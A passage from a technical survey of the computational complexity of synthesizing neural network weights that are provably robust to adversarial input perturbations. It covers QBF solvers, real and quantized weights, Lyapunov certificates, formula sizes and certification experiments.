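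In the 2026 event, the main track had 306 formulas in CNF, most of them with more than two quantifier blocks. CAQE won with 154 solved, and all the eligible solvers together decided 188. Peyrer and Pulina also give results for new families with only two blocks:

| Family | Format | Formulas | Average variables | Decided by at least one solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic programs, such as Sudoku and graph colouring | CNF | 30 | 1,644 | 30 |
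| Differences between product configurations, from bicycles to the Linux kernel | CNF | 16 | 428,237 | 7 |
| The same configuration problems | Circuit | 16 | 19,990 | 2 |
| Synthesis of systems from specifications | Circuit | 25 | 193 | 20 |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Five of the synthesis problems remained unsolved even though they averaged fewer than 200 variables; their circuits averaged 243,962 gates. Solvers decided more of the configuration problems in CNF than in a circuit format, so a circuit format does not always help.

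None of the new families in 2017 or 2026 involves neural networks, so these results give only a rough idea of how the same solvers would perform on robust weight synthesis.

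## Real-valued inputs and weights

The formulas so far use only bits, but designers usually describe a ReLU network with real numbers. A network multiplies its inputs by its weights, so the conditions on an unknown real input stay linear as long as the weights are constants. If the weights are unknown real numbers too, the conditions contain products of unknowns. Wurm uses this difference to sort problems about networks into complexity classes.

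### Real inputs with weights from a finite set

Suppose each weight comes from a finite set, such as {−1, +1} or the 256 values of an 8-bit integer, while the attacker can choose any real input within distance ε of the example. We can then describe the network in the language of real addition, which combines linear equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". A ReLU neuron with sum z and output a becomes

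(z ≥ 0 ∧ a = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ a = 0).

A choice of weight is another "or". If w is −1 or +1, the product p of w and a is

(w = 1 ∧ p = a) ∨ (w = −1 ∧ p = −a).

The product of an 8-bit weight and *a* is a sum of eight terms. Each bit of the weight determines whether its term is zero or a fixed multiple of *a*, and both are linear in *a*.

Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding sentences of real addition with two blocks of quantifiers, ∃ followed by ∀, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, as 2QBF is. Robust weight synthesis with a finite set of weights therefore stays in Σ₂ᴾ, even though the attacker can choose among infinitely many inputs. The neurons' outputs are universally quantified along with the attacker's inputs, and the constraints that define them form part of a premise, as with the auxiliary variables in the Boolean formula.

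Having infinitely many possible inputs is not a problem because whenever an attack exists, one has a short description. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) outlines the argument for a network with known weights. Once we guess which ReLUs output zero, the rest of the network is linear, and the search for an attack becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Any linear program with a solution has one with polynomially many digits. Marro and Lombardi's assumption of finite precision is therefore unnecessary here.

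Membership in Σ₂ᴾ also means that the problem can be translated into a 2QBF in polynomial time. The translation could give every input enough bits to write down such a solution, but each addition in the network would then need a circuit for very long numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers avoid this by combining a SAT solver with separate arithmetic procedures that handle the linear inequalities directly.

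Wurm classifies a closely related problem, network repair, which is to change at most k weights of a given network so that its outputs meet a linear condition throughout a region of inputs. If k is at least the number of adjustable weights and the region is a perturbation set, network repair is robust weight synthesis for one example.

For weights from a finite grid, Wurm proves that repair is in Σ₂ᴾ and conjectures that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Membership in Σ₂ᴾ only bounds the difficulty from above, but the idea behind Marro and Lombardi's completeness theorem also gives a lower bound if the designer may fix most of the weights in advance. Adjustable weights on a constant input represent the ∃ variables, as in the construction for binarized networks.

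### Real weights

With real unknown weights, the second layer multiplies its weights by activations that already depend on the first layer's weights. The conditions are now polynomial, and two further complexity classes become relevant:

- ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to the question of whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities.
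- ∃∀ℝ is the corresponding class for sentences of the form "there exist real numbers such that, for all real numbers, a combination of polynomial conditions holds".

The equation w(1 − w) = 0 forces w to be 0 or 1, so ∃ℝ contains NP, and ∃∀ℝ contains Σ₂ᴾ for the same reason. Both classes lie within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Oracle Separations for ℝPH* (Hamm, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) proves that ∃ℝ, ∃∀ℝ and PSPACE are all different when every machine can look up answers in the same random table. This is evidence that they differ for ordinary computers, but not a proof, because some classes known to be equal also differ in that setting.

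Real witnesses can be too long to write down. If a network applies the same weight w twice and must turn the input 1 into exactly 2, then w² = 2, so w cannot be a fraction. Inequalities can also force long numbers. The conditions x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ x₁², x₃ ≥ x₂² and so on force xₙ to be at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, which has more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ binary digits. The argument that puts repair in Σ₂ᴾ requires weights that can be written down in a short form, so it no longer applies.

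Wurm shows that the products alone are enough to cause this jump in complexity. The proof uses networks whose activation is the identity, so each neuron outputs its sum. With fixed weights, such a network is a linear function, and checking it takes polynomial time. Wurm then lets each weight vary within a small interval around its stored value, as it might after a memory fault, and asks whether some weights and some input give an unsafe output.

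The construction encodes the condition u · v = 1 using two neurons that output u and v, and one uncertain weight q shared by two edges. The first edge leads from the neuron for u and produces q · u. The second leads from a constant input of 1 and produces q. If the unsafe region requires q = v and q · u = 1, then u · v = 1. Conditions of this form, together with sums such as u + v = t, can express any problem in ∃ℝ.

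| Problem | Quantifiers | Wurm's result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with weights from a finite grid | ∃ weights, ∀ inputs | In Σ₂ᴾ |
| Repair with real weights | ∃ weights, ∀ inputs | In ∃∀ℝ |
| Weight faults: is an unsafe output possible? | ∃ weights, ∃ input | ∃ℝ-complete, even for identity neurons |
| Weight faults: is every output safe? | ∀ weights, ∀ inputs | Complete for ∀ℝ, the mirror image of ∃ℝ, for ReLU networks |

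The fault problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the intervals are very narrow, so more precise hardware would not move it to an easier class. But the proof relies on weights shared between edges, as in convolutional networks. Wurm leaves open the case where each edge has its own weight. The result on repair with real weights is again only an upper bound, and completeness for ∃∀ℝ is a conjecture.

Real weights have the same effect in ordinary training, where there is no attacker. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies the problem of deciding whether some weights bring the training error below a given limit. With real weights, this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, even for one hidden layer. For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete if each weight may have only polynomially many bits. The ReLU matters in deep networks because an activation such as z² can double the number of digits in every layer.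 The paper proves that with such activations, the problem is not in NP even when the weights' bits are limited, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Hamm and colleagues also think that ∃ℝ-complete problems are typically harder in practice than NP-complete ones. SAT and integer programming solvers often find provably optimal answers to very large problems. Fast methods for ∃ℝ-complete problems mostly use gradient descent, which can stop at a poor solution. Hamm and colleagues give neural network training as a counterexample, because it works well on a huge scale, though without proof that no better weights exist.

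### What rounding to a grid loses

A designer can avoid real numbers by restricting the weights and inputs to a grid of values. Restricting the weights leaves the designer fewer options, so it can make a true sentence false. For example, if a weight must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, no multiple of ½ will work. Restricting the inputs can make a false sentence true, and so certify a fragile network as robust, because the attacker has fewer inputs to choose from.

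Consider a network with one input that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(x − ¾).

This function f is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but rises to ¼ at x = ½. Suppose the label is wrong whenever f(x) is above 0.2. An attacker who can choose only 0 or 1 fails, but one who can also choose any number in between succeeds by choosing x = ½.

A grid is safe if the correct label wins by enough at every grid point. Let the margin be the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Let L be a slope bound, meaning that the margin changes by at most L · r when no input moves by more than r. If the grid has spacing s and reaches the edges of the perturbation set, every allowed input is within s/2 of a grid point. The network is therefore robust on the whole set if, at every grid point,

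**margin > L · s/2.**

In the example, the margin is 0.2 − f(x) and L is 1. The grid {0, 1} has spacing 1, so the margin at the grid points would have to exceed ½, but it is only 0.2. If we raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, the network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.05. A spacing of 1/8 is too coarse to prove this because L · s/2 is 0.0625, but a spacing of 1/16 is enough.

The condition is more demanding for images because all the pixels can change at once. If the margin is a weighted sum of 784 pixels with weights of ±0.1, L is 78.4. With 256 grey levels between 0 and 1, the margin must then exceed 0.15. In deeper networks, a simple bound on the slope is the product of each layer's largest sum of absolute weights, which can greatly overestimate the true slope.

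The ∃∀ formula can include the required margin, with an L that is valid for all permitted weights. Any witness is then robust against real-valued attacks. But the answer "false" would no longer prove that robust weights don't exist, since the margins of robust weights might be too small.

This concern doesn't apply to images stored in 8 bits per pixel, as in MNIST. An attacker who has to submit an image file can't use a value between two grey levels, so the grid is the exact perturbation set. The same is true of someone who alters the scene in front of an 8-bit camera. The concern remains when the guarantee is about a physical quantity, such as the position and speed of a robot.

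Rounding the weights after a search is also risky. Wurm notes that repair tools search over real weights and round the result, so they solve a different problem from searching over grid weights. Wurm's work on backdoors includes a small network in which a trigger value of ½ succeeds but 0 and 1 fail. A designer who rounds the weights of a robust network has to certify the network again.

### Floating-point and quantized networks

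A proof about real numbers may not hold on a computer, which rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the computer can't store 100,000,001 exactly. The same numbers in a different order, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, give 1. Programs that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore compute different outputs.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) turns this into an attack on robustness proofs. Jia and Rinard looked for images on which an exact verifier declared the network robust by a margin smaller than the rounding error, then found altered images within the allowed distance that the actual program misclassified. The attack worked on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and different programs for running the same network had different rounding errors.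 Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier has to model the rounding exactly or allow for the largest possible error. Requiring a margin can allow for that error if the error bound holds for the program and hardware in use.

Quantized networks avoid the ambiguity because they use integer arithmetic with fixed rounding rules. But the real-valued network is a poor substitute for the quantized one, and more bits do not always bring the two closer. For example, a neuron's sum might be 5/16 in a network that rounds to the nearest available value, with ties going up. The result is ½ with one binary digit after the point, ¼ with two and ⅜ with three. If the label depends on whether the result exceeds 0.3, the label changes twice as the precision increases.

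In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) measured how often quantization changes whether an image is robust. They trained a digit classifier with 890 neurons, quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits, and compared exact results for 244 test images. At 6 bits, 25% of the images were robust in the real-valued network but vulnerable to attack in the quantized one, and for 3.3% the reverse was true. At 10 bits, each kind of mismatch affected 0.4% of the images.

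Exact reasoning about these networks is slow. Giacobbe and colleagues translated every addition and multiplication into operations on bits, and the solver's running time roughly doubled with each extra bit of precision. The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. To achieve these times, they had to add the terms of each sum in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. With the usual method of adding each term to a running total, every check above 6 bits exceeded the 16-hour limit.

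The weights in these checks were known, and multiplying by a known weight takes only shifts and additions. But a textbook circuit for multiplying two unknown 8-bit numbers has 64 "and" gates and about 56 one-bit adders. The classifier has 52,544 weights, so with 8-bit weights and activations, its products alone would need about 3.4 million "and" gates for each training example. A binarized network of the same shape needs one agreement gate per weight.

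Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification may refer to individual bits of the output. Verification is NP-complete for real-valued networks, so it appears to be harder for quantized ones, but the proof uses exponentially long numbers. It gives each variable of a quantified formula a bit vector with one position for every setting of the ∀ variables.

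For example, the formula ∃x ∀y (x = y) says that some x equals every y. The vector for y is 01, with one bit for each of its values. The network allows only 00 or 11 for x, because x has to stay the same whatever y is. Comparing x and y bit by bit, with 1 for a match, gives 10 or 01, but the specification requires 11, so the formula is false. With k universal variables, the vectors have 2ᵏ bits, but writing that length into the problem takes only k + 1 binary digits.

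Alsmann and colleagues attribute the hardness to this combination of bit-level specifications and a width given separately as a short number. If the weights are already stored at the given width, finding a violation is NP-complete for both linear and bit-level specifications. Certifying an ordinary 8-bit network is therefore still in coNP, and synthesizing robust 8-bit weights is still in Σ₂ᴾ.

### A loop over a continuous domain

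The counterexample-guided loop also works with real numbers, and control engineers use it to prove that a system is stable. Suppose a system's state x changes at the rate f(x) and the system is at rest at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at rest, and at every other state in a region it satisfies

V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

The second condition means that V falls as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system is stable and returns to rest from nearby states. When V is a neural network, the search for it again has two quantifiers: there exist weights such that, for all states in the region, both conditions hold.

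*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) replaces the designer's SAT solver with a learner that trains the weights on a finite sample of states. It replaces the attacker's SAT solver with an SMT solver that searches the whole region for a violation. One example has two state variables, x and y, that change at the rates −x + xy and −y. The network has two hidden neurons, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs, and the region is a disc of radius 100. The loop found a valid Lyapunov function on its third attempt, after two counterexamples.

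This example is small enough to check by hand. Among the functions the network can represent are those of the form V = x² + cy², which change at the rate

2x²(y − 1) − 2cy².

With c = 1, the state (10, 2) is a counterexample because the rate there is 200 − 8 = 192. A learner with this state in its sample has to choose c above 25. With c = 2,500, the rate is negative throughout the disc except at rest, because the first term is positive only when y is above 1, and then (y − 1)/y² is at most ¼ and x² is below 10,000.

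Abate and colleagues' loop scales poorly with the size of the network and the region. With two hidden neurons, it took 0.06 seconds for a radius of 10 and 48 seconds for a radius of 200, and it timed out at 500. With two hidden layers, of five and two neurons, it timed out at a radius of 100.

Recent work handles more complicated systems. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, learn a controller together with its Lyapunov function and allow for outside disturbances. Their six test systems include a robot arm and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and whose state usually consists of six numbers. Their verifier divides the region into boxes and uses networks with a built-in slope bound. A slope bound alone leaves an error proportional to the width of a box, so they add bounds on higher derivatives. With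 a bound on the second derivative, for instance, halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. The verifier then needs fewer halvings, each of which splits a six-dimensional box into 64 smaller ones.

Other designs also keep verification manageable. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives each part of a connected system its own Lyapunov function. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses mixed-integer programs, which combine linear or quadratic conditions with whole-number variables, and enlarges the certified region step by step. All of these systems have far fewer inputs than an image classifier.

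### Why the loop may never stop, and how tolerances help

With finitely many weight settings, the loop always ends. With real weights, it can go on forever even when a witness exists. Consider the sentence

∃w ∈ [0, 1] ∀x ∈ [0, 1]: x ≤ w.

The only witness is w = 1. Suppose the learner always proposes the smallest w that fits the counterexamples so far, and the verifier returns the point halfway between w and 1. The candidates are then 0, ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on. Each counterexample rules out infinitely many weights, but the loop never reaches 1.

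Abate and colleagues state that their loop is also not guaranteed to end. They found that a single counterexample could lead to a long series of others nearby, so they add random states from the neighbourhood of each one. Exact methods that always finish exist for polynomial conditions, but they take doubly exponential time, according to *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018).

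Another solution is to accept a small error. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) introduced solvers that use a chosen tolerance δ. They answer either "unsatisfiable", which means that the original conditions have no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that the conditions have a solution if each inequality may fail by up to δ. When both answers are correct, the solver may give either. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a widely used solver of this kind. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.001 lets the loop stop after ten counterexamples, at w = 1023/1024.

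Kong and colleagues extended the idea to ∃∀ sentences. Their solver works on boxes of weight settings instead of testing one setting at a time. It starts with a box that contains all the permitted weights, uses counterexamples to cut parts away, and splits the box when it can cut no further. The boxes keep shrinking, so the process always ends.

The search for counterexamples has its own numerical error, δ′, which could produce false counterexamples. The solver therefore looks only for violations of at least ε, where δ′ < ε < δ. Because ε is larger than δ′, any violation it finds is real. If it finds none, the conditions hold to within ε, which is less than the tolerance δ.

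An answer of "δ-satisfiable" does not prove that a classifier is robust, because the correct label could still score up to δ below another label. The designer can fix this by requiring a margin of at least 2δ, which leaves a margin of at least δ after the error. An answer of "unsatisfiable" then rules out only weights with a margin of 2δ or more, so robust weights with smaller margins may still exist.

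A fixed margin doesn't work for Lyapunov functions near the resting point, where V and its rate of change both approach zero and eventually become smaller than any tolerance. Methods that use a fixed margin therefore often leave out a small region around that point, so they can prove that the system ends up near rest but not that it settles there. Abate and colleagues avoid this limitation by using polynomial activations and an exact solver. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also covers the resting point and demonstrates its method on two systems.

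## How fast the formula grows and what solvers have managed

Binarized networks give the smallest formulas, so they are the best case for the 2QBF approach, but even a single ordinary layer is large. If a layer has 100 binarized neurons and each takes all 784 pixels of a black-and-white image as input, the layer has 78,400 one-bit weights, all of them unknown in robust weight synthesis.

### Counting the clauses

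Each neuron compares its weights with the pixels, counts the agreements and checks the count against a threshold. Each comparison takes four clauses, so the 784 comparisons take 3,136 clauses per neuron.

Full adders can do the counting. A full adder is a small circuit that adds three bits and writes the result as a two-digit binary number. The lower digit takes eight clauses and the upper digit takes six. Each full adder replaces three bits with two, so reducing 784 bits to the ten digits of their total takes 774 full adders. Seven smaller adders, with seven clauses each, deal with leftover pairs of bits. One neuron therefore takes

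784 · 4 + 774 · 14 + 7 · 7 = 14,021 clauses,

plus a few dozen to compare the total with the threshold. For one image, the layer takes 1.4 million clauses. A separate copy for each of the 60,000 training images in MNIST takes 84 billion. At about 3.4 literals per clause and four bytes per literal, that is about 1.2 terabytes. If all the images share one perturbation, the copies can also share their agreement gates, which lowers the total to 65 billion clauses.

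A sequential counter is much larger. With a threshold of 392, half the number of inputs, it has 784 × 392 = 307,328 auxiliary variables and about 1.2 million clauses per neuron. Roughly half of the counter is unnecessary. Some of its variables are always false, such as one that stands for six true literals among the first five. Others stand for counts too low to reach 392 even if all the remaining literals are true.

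| Encoding | One neuron | 100 neurons | 100 neurons, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adders | 14,000 clauses | 1.4 million | 84 billion |
| Sequential counter, trimmed | 620,000 clauses | 62 million | 3.7 trillion |
| Sequential counter, in full | 1.2 million clauses | 123 million | 7.4 trillion |

The sequential counter's extra clauses help a solver make inferences early. Suppose one input of each of two full adders is true and the other four inputs are unassigned. At least two literals are true, but none of the adders' output digits is determined, so the solver can infer nothing about the total. With a sequential counter, the solver immediately sets the variable for "at least two" to true.

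The SAT solvers of Jia and Rinard and of Yang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by treating each neuron as a single constraint. For 60,000 images with shared agreement gates, the layer then takes six million constraints of 784 literals each, or about 19 gigabytes, which fits in a large server's memory. These solvers handle only existential variables, so they could be used inside a counterexample-guided loop but could not decide the whole 2QBF.

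### Weights, examples and counterexamples

The formula and the search space grow for different reasons:

| Addition | Effect on the formula | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | About 18 more clauses in every copy of the layer | Twice as many weight settings |
| One training example | One more copy of the network | One more condition on the weights |
| One counterexample in the loop | One more copy of the network for each example | Fewer remaining weight settings |
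| One more pixel that the attacker can change | A few more clauses | Two or three times as many perturbations |

Only the designer's formula gains copies of the layer during the loop. The attacker's solver is given the weights and can attack one image at a time, so its formula stays about the same size. The designer's copies need no agreement gates, so each has 1.1 million clauses. Ten examples and 100 counterexamples therefore produce 1,000 copies, or about 1.1 billion clauses.

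The 78,400 weights have 2⁷⁸⁴⁰⁰ settings, or about 10²³⁶⁰⁰. Many of these describe the same layer with its neurons in a different order, but 100 neurons have only about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, so leaving out the duplicates hardly reduces the number. The attacker can choose from at most 3⁷⁸⁴ perturbations of a greyscale image, and fewer if some pixels are black, because a black pixel can't get darker. An image with 600 black pixels and 184 grey ones has 2⁶⁰⁰ × 3¹⁸⁴ perturbations, or about 10²⁶⁸.

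These numbers make it infeasible to try every case, but they predict solving time poorly. Solvers routinely determine whether an attack exists in perturbation sets far too large to list, and the time they take depends mostly on the network.

### Certification with known weights

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, which has 197,800 weights. They used MNIST and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with pictures behind the digits. From each dataset they took 200 test images that the network classified correctly, and they gave the solver 300 seconds per image. An image counts as solved if the solver either finds an attack or proves that none exists. With an ordinary SAT solver, the results out of 200 were:

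| Largest change per pixel, in grey levels | MNIST, solved | Picture backgrounds, solved | Picture backgrounds, proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 191 | 138 |
| 3 | 187 | 107 | 20 |
| 5 | 191 | 104 | 3 |

On MNIST, a stronger attacker made the problem slightly easier because the solver could find an attack sooner. But on the images with picture backgrounds, raising the attacker's limit from one grey level to three increased the number of unsolved cases from 9 to 93.

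The formulas had about 5 million clauses on average and 12 million at most. They were this small, despite using sequential counters, because the weights were known. If the attacker can't move a pixel across its black-and-white threshold, that pixel's agreement with a known weight is a constant and drops out of the count. If the weights were unknown, the agreement would still be a variable, so the first layer alone would need about 246 million clauses with full sequential counters.

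Integer programming slowed sharply at a similar size. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) looked for the strongest attack on each image, which is harder than finding just any attack. The attacker could change each pixel by 1% of the brightness range. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the solver took 27 seconds on average and always found the optimum. With two layers of 200 neurons, it took 777 seconds, 29 times as long for little more than twice as many weights. With larger perturbations, most runs reached the time limit of 1,800 seconds.

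Khalil and colleagues also developed a faster method that works backwards through the network one layer at a time. It handled layers of 500 neurons, but it can only find attacks, not prove that none exist.

Jia and Rinard removed most of these difficulties by changing both the networks and the solver. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, and trained them to be easy to certify. For MNIST, the smaller architecture has about 166,000 weights and the larger one about two million, although training sets most of them to zero. No case on MNIST or CIFAR-10 exceeded the time limit of 120 seconds per image.

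| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Certified accuracy, small network | Certified accuracy, large network | Average time per image, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.29% | 91.68% | 0.11 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.42% | 77.59% | 0.12 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.13% | 30.49% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.93% | 22.55% | 0.18 s |

The times include building the formula, which took far longer than solving it.

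The way a network was trained greatly affected solving time. One training technique penalizes high thresholds. A neuron that switches as soon as a few of its inputs are true is more predictable than one that needs half of them, so the solver can settle its output earlier. Without the penalty, solving time for the large MNIST network averaged 2,443 seconds across 40 test images, and some runs reached the one-hour limit. With the strongest penalty, the average was 0.005 seconds, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.88% to 96.26%.

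The position of the zero weights mattered too. In one comparison, two small MNIST networks had similar overall shares of zero weights, 81% and 84%, but their first-layer shares were 16% and 91%. Solving took 756 seconds on average for the first and 0.002 seconds for the second.

This could be a problem for the counterexample-guided loop, which has to certify whatever weights the designer's solver proposes, because a SAT solver isn't guided toward weights that are easy to certify. The designer could add requirements for many zero weights and low thresholds to the formula, but then the answer "false" would rule out only networks that meet those requirements.

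More recently, Yang and colleagues ran their solver on 960 robustness problems for binarized networks and decided each one within 75 seconds, compared with up to 309 seconds for Jia and Rinard's solver. Attacks existed in 835 cases, and the networks were robust in the other 125.

*Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* translates the attack problem into a form that suits quantum annealers and similar machines, which search for the lowest value of a quadratic function of bits. The largest case was a digit classifier with seven hidden neurons and 66% accuracy, where the attacker could flip up to 128 of 256 chosen pixels. The translation had 2,235 variables and more than a million constraints, and a heuristic solver on conventional hardware found an attack that satisfied all of them. On a smaller problem, the best result from a quantum annealer satisfied 356 of 1,273 constraints.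 Failing to find an attack with such a heuristic doesn't prove the network robust, so the method doesn't expand the set of networks that can be certified.

### Exact distances

An exact solver can also compute the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different label. This gives more information than certification, because it shows whether the network is robust around that image at every perturbation radius.

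Marro and Lombardi did this for ReLU networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They trained nine networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used roughly 2,300 test images from each dataset. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, equivalent to running a single processor core for more than five years. That averages 1.1 core-hours for each of the roughly 41,000 combinations of image and network, including the time spent on heuristic attacks, test runs and cases that the solver left unsettled.

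The time each check takes matters because the loop may have to check every training image before it accepts a set of weights. At 1.1 core-hours per image, checking all 60,000 images would take 66,000 core-hours. At 0.016 seconds per image, the average Jia and Rinard measured for their small MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, it would take 16 minutes. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for exact distances in ReLU networks, while the second is for a single radius in binarized networks trained for easy certification.

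### Exact training without an attacker

Before the first counterexample, the designer's solver must find weights that fit the examples, as in ordinary training. An exact solver can prove that no better weights exist, but only for small problems.

In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained networks with weights of −1, 0 and +1 by combining mixed-integer programming with constraint programming, a search method that repeatedly narrows the possible values of each variable. In 2020, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith used mixed-integer programs with several measures of training error.

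*Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* gives measurements for networks with one hidden layer, binary activations, and weights anywhere between −1 and 1. Each run had a 24-hour limit. The experiments on artificial data used 100 inputs per example, 20 to 100 hidden neurons, and 10 to 160 training examples. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

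The networks for a breast cancer dataset of 699 cases, with nine inputs per case, had 25 or 50 hidden neurons. The solver found a provably optimal fit to the training data in three of four runs and came within 0.51% of the optimum in the fourth. Test accuracy was only 69% to 84%, compared with 91% for conventionally trained ReLU networks of the same size. A local search, which optimizes some layers while holding the others fixed, reached 95% with 25 neurons.

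The mixed-integer program needs one integer variable per neuron for each example. With 100 hidden neurons and two outputs, 160 examples require 16,320 such variables. With 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs, all of MNIST requires 6.6 million. According to the paper, the exact method needs too much computation for larger datasets, larger networks or integer weights.

Training for robustness reaches this limit quickly because each perturbed version of an image counts as another training example for the designer's solver. A limit of 160 examples would allow ten images with 16 versions each. A single black-and-white image of 784 pixels has 785 versions if the attacker can flip at most one pixel, though the loop may need only some of them.

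### The full sentence with both quantifiers

None of these experiments gave a QBF solver the full sentence "there exist weights such that, for all perturbations, the labels are correct". The certification experiments start from known weights, and the training experiments include no adversarial perturbations. The new problem families in recent QBF competitions do not include this problem either, so any estimate of how well a QBF solver could handle it must rely on results for its separate parts and for formulas from other fields.

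A full adder has five gates, so the layer of 100 neurons has about 467,000 gates for one image. The synthesis problems in the 2026 competition averaged about half as many gates, and solvers decided most of them, so circuit size alone does not make the problem infeasible. But those problems had fewer than 200 quantified variables on average, while the layer has 78,400 weights.

A network with a similar number of variables would be tiny. The smallest digit classifier in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* reads images of 5 × 5 pixels, padded to 31 inputs, and has seven hidden neurons and ten outputs. With free weights and 16 pixels that the attacker can flip, it would have 287 ∃ variables and 16 ∀ variables, not counting auxiliary ones. Current QBF solvers may be able to solve a formula of that size, although the number of variables is weak evidence of difficulty. The trained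 network classified only 43% of test images correctly, so a robust version would have little practical value.

### Do robust weights exist at these sizes?

Small networks often have robust weights when the list of examples is short, so a faster solver could be useful. If no perturbation sets with different labels overlap, a layer of 100 neurons with free integer biases is enough for up to 100 examples labelled + and any number labelled −. The formula is then true, and we can write down a witness without any search by using the construction with one hidden neuron per positive example.

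Certified networks provide longer lists of images for which the formula is known to be true. Jia and Rinard's small network was correct and provably robust on 89.29% of the 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1. The ∃∀ formula for those 8,929 images and that architecture is therefore true, and the trained weights are a witness. The experiment doesn't settle whether the formula is true for all 10,000 images, because other weights might succeed where these failed.

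For large datasets with noisy labels, there is a general obstacle. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting such data with a smooth function takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of a few distributions, on which any smooth function is almost constant outside a small fraction of inputs. Uniformly random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
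- The labels contain random noise that no function of the input can predict.
- The network fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, so it has partly memorized the noise.

Suppose there are N examples with d inputs each, scaled to a length of about 1, and the network has P parameters of moderate size. Its steepest slope is then at least of order

**√(N · d / P)**

up to logarithmic factors. To keep the slope bounded as the dataset grows, the network needs on the order of N · d parameters, whereas about N are enough to fit the labels without regard to smoothness.

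A fixed function with slope L varies by only about L/√d over typical inputs. The probability that such small variations match the noise on N independent examples is at most about e^(−cNd/L²), where c depends on how closely the function has to fit. With P parameters of one bit each, there are at most 2ᴾ functions to choose from, so if P is much smaller than Nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them matches the noise.

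For the MNIST training set, N · d is about 47 million, which is 600 times the number of weights in the layer of 100 neurons. If the theorem's assumptions held, a network with only as many parameters as that layer has weights would need a slope about 24 times as steep as a network with N · d parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But MNIST labels contain little noise, and a network can be robust on clean data with far fewer parameters. Jia and Rinard's network has about 166,000 weights, while N · d for the 8,929 certified test images is 7 million. This selection of images favours the network because it leaves out every case in which the network failed.

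The theorem also doesn't apply directly to binarized networks, because the sign function jumps and so has no finite slope. Von Berg and colleagues' result on quantized networks is closer to the problem here. It has the same N · d scaling and also depends on noise. Neither result rules out robustness against very small changes. Kim and colleagues found that ReLU networks need almost no extra parameters for that kind of robustness.

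The artificial data in the exact training experiments come closer to the theorem's assumptions, because a third of the examples had random labels. With 160 examples of 100 inputs, N · d is 16,000, while the largest network had 10,200 weights. These numbers are too close for a bound with unspecified constants to show whether a smooth fit exists. Deciding whether robust weights exist for such a dataset would require solving the ∃∀ problem itself.

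## Methods that avoid the two-quantifier problem

Designers of robust classifiers rarely try to solve the ∃∀ problem directly. Most methods remove the "for all" over attacks from the search for weights. For simple models, a short list of checks can replace it exactly. Other methods impose a stricter condition that has no quantifier, search for attacks without covering them all, or keep the existing weights and check each input as it arrives.

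### Robust decision trees

In a decision tree, each inner node compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one range of values per feature. An L∞ perturbation set is also a box. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap for every feature, so a program can list the leaves an attacker can reach without searching for an attack.

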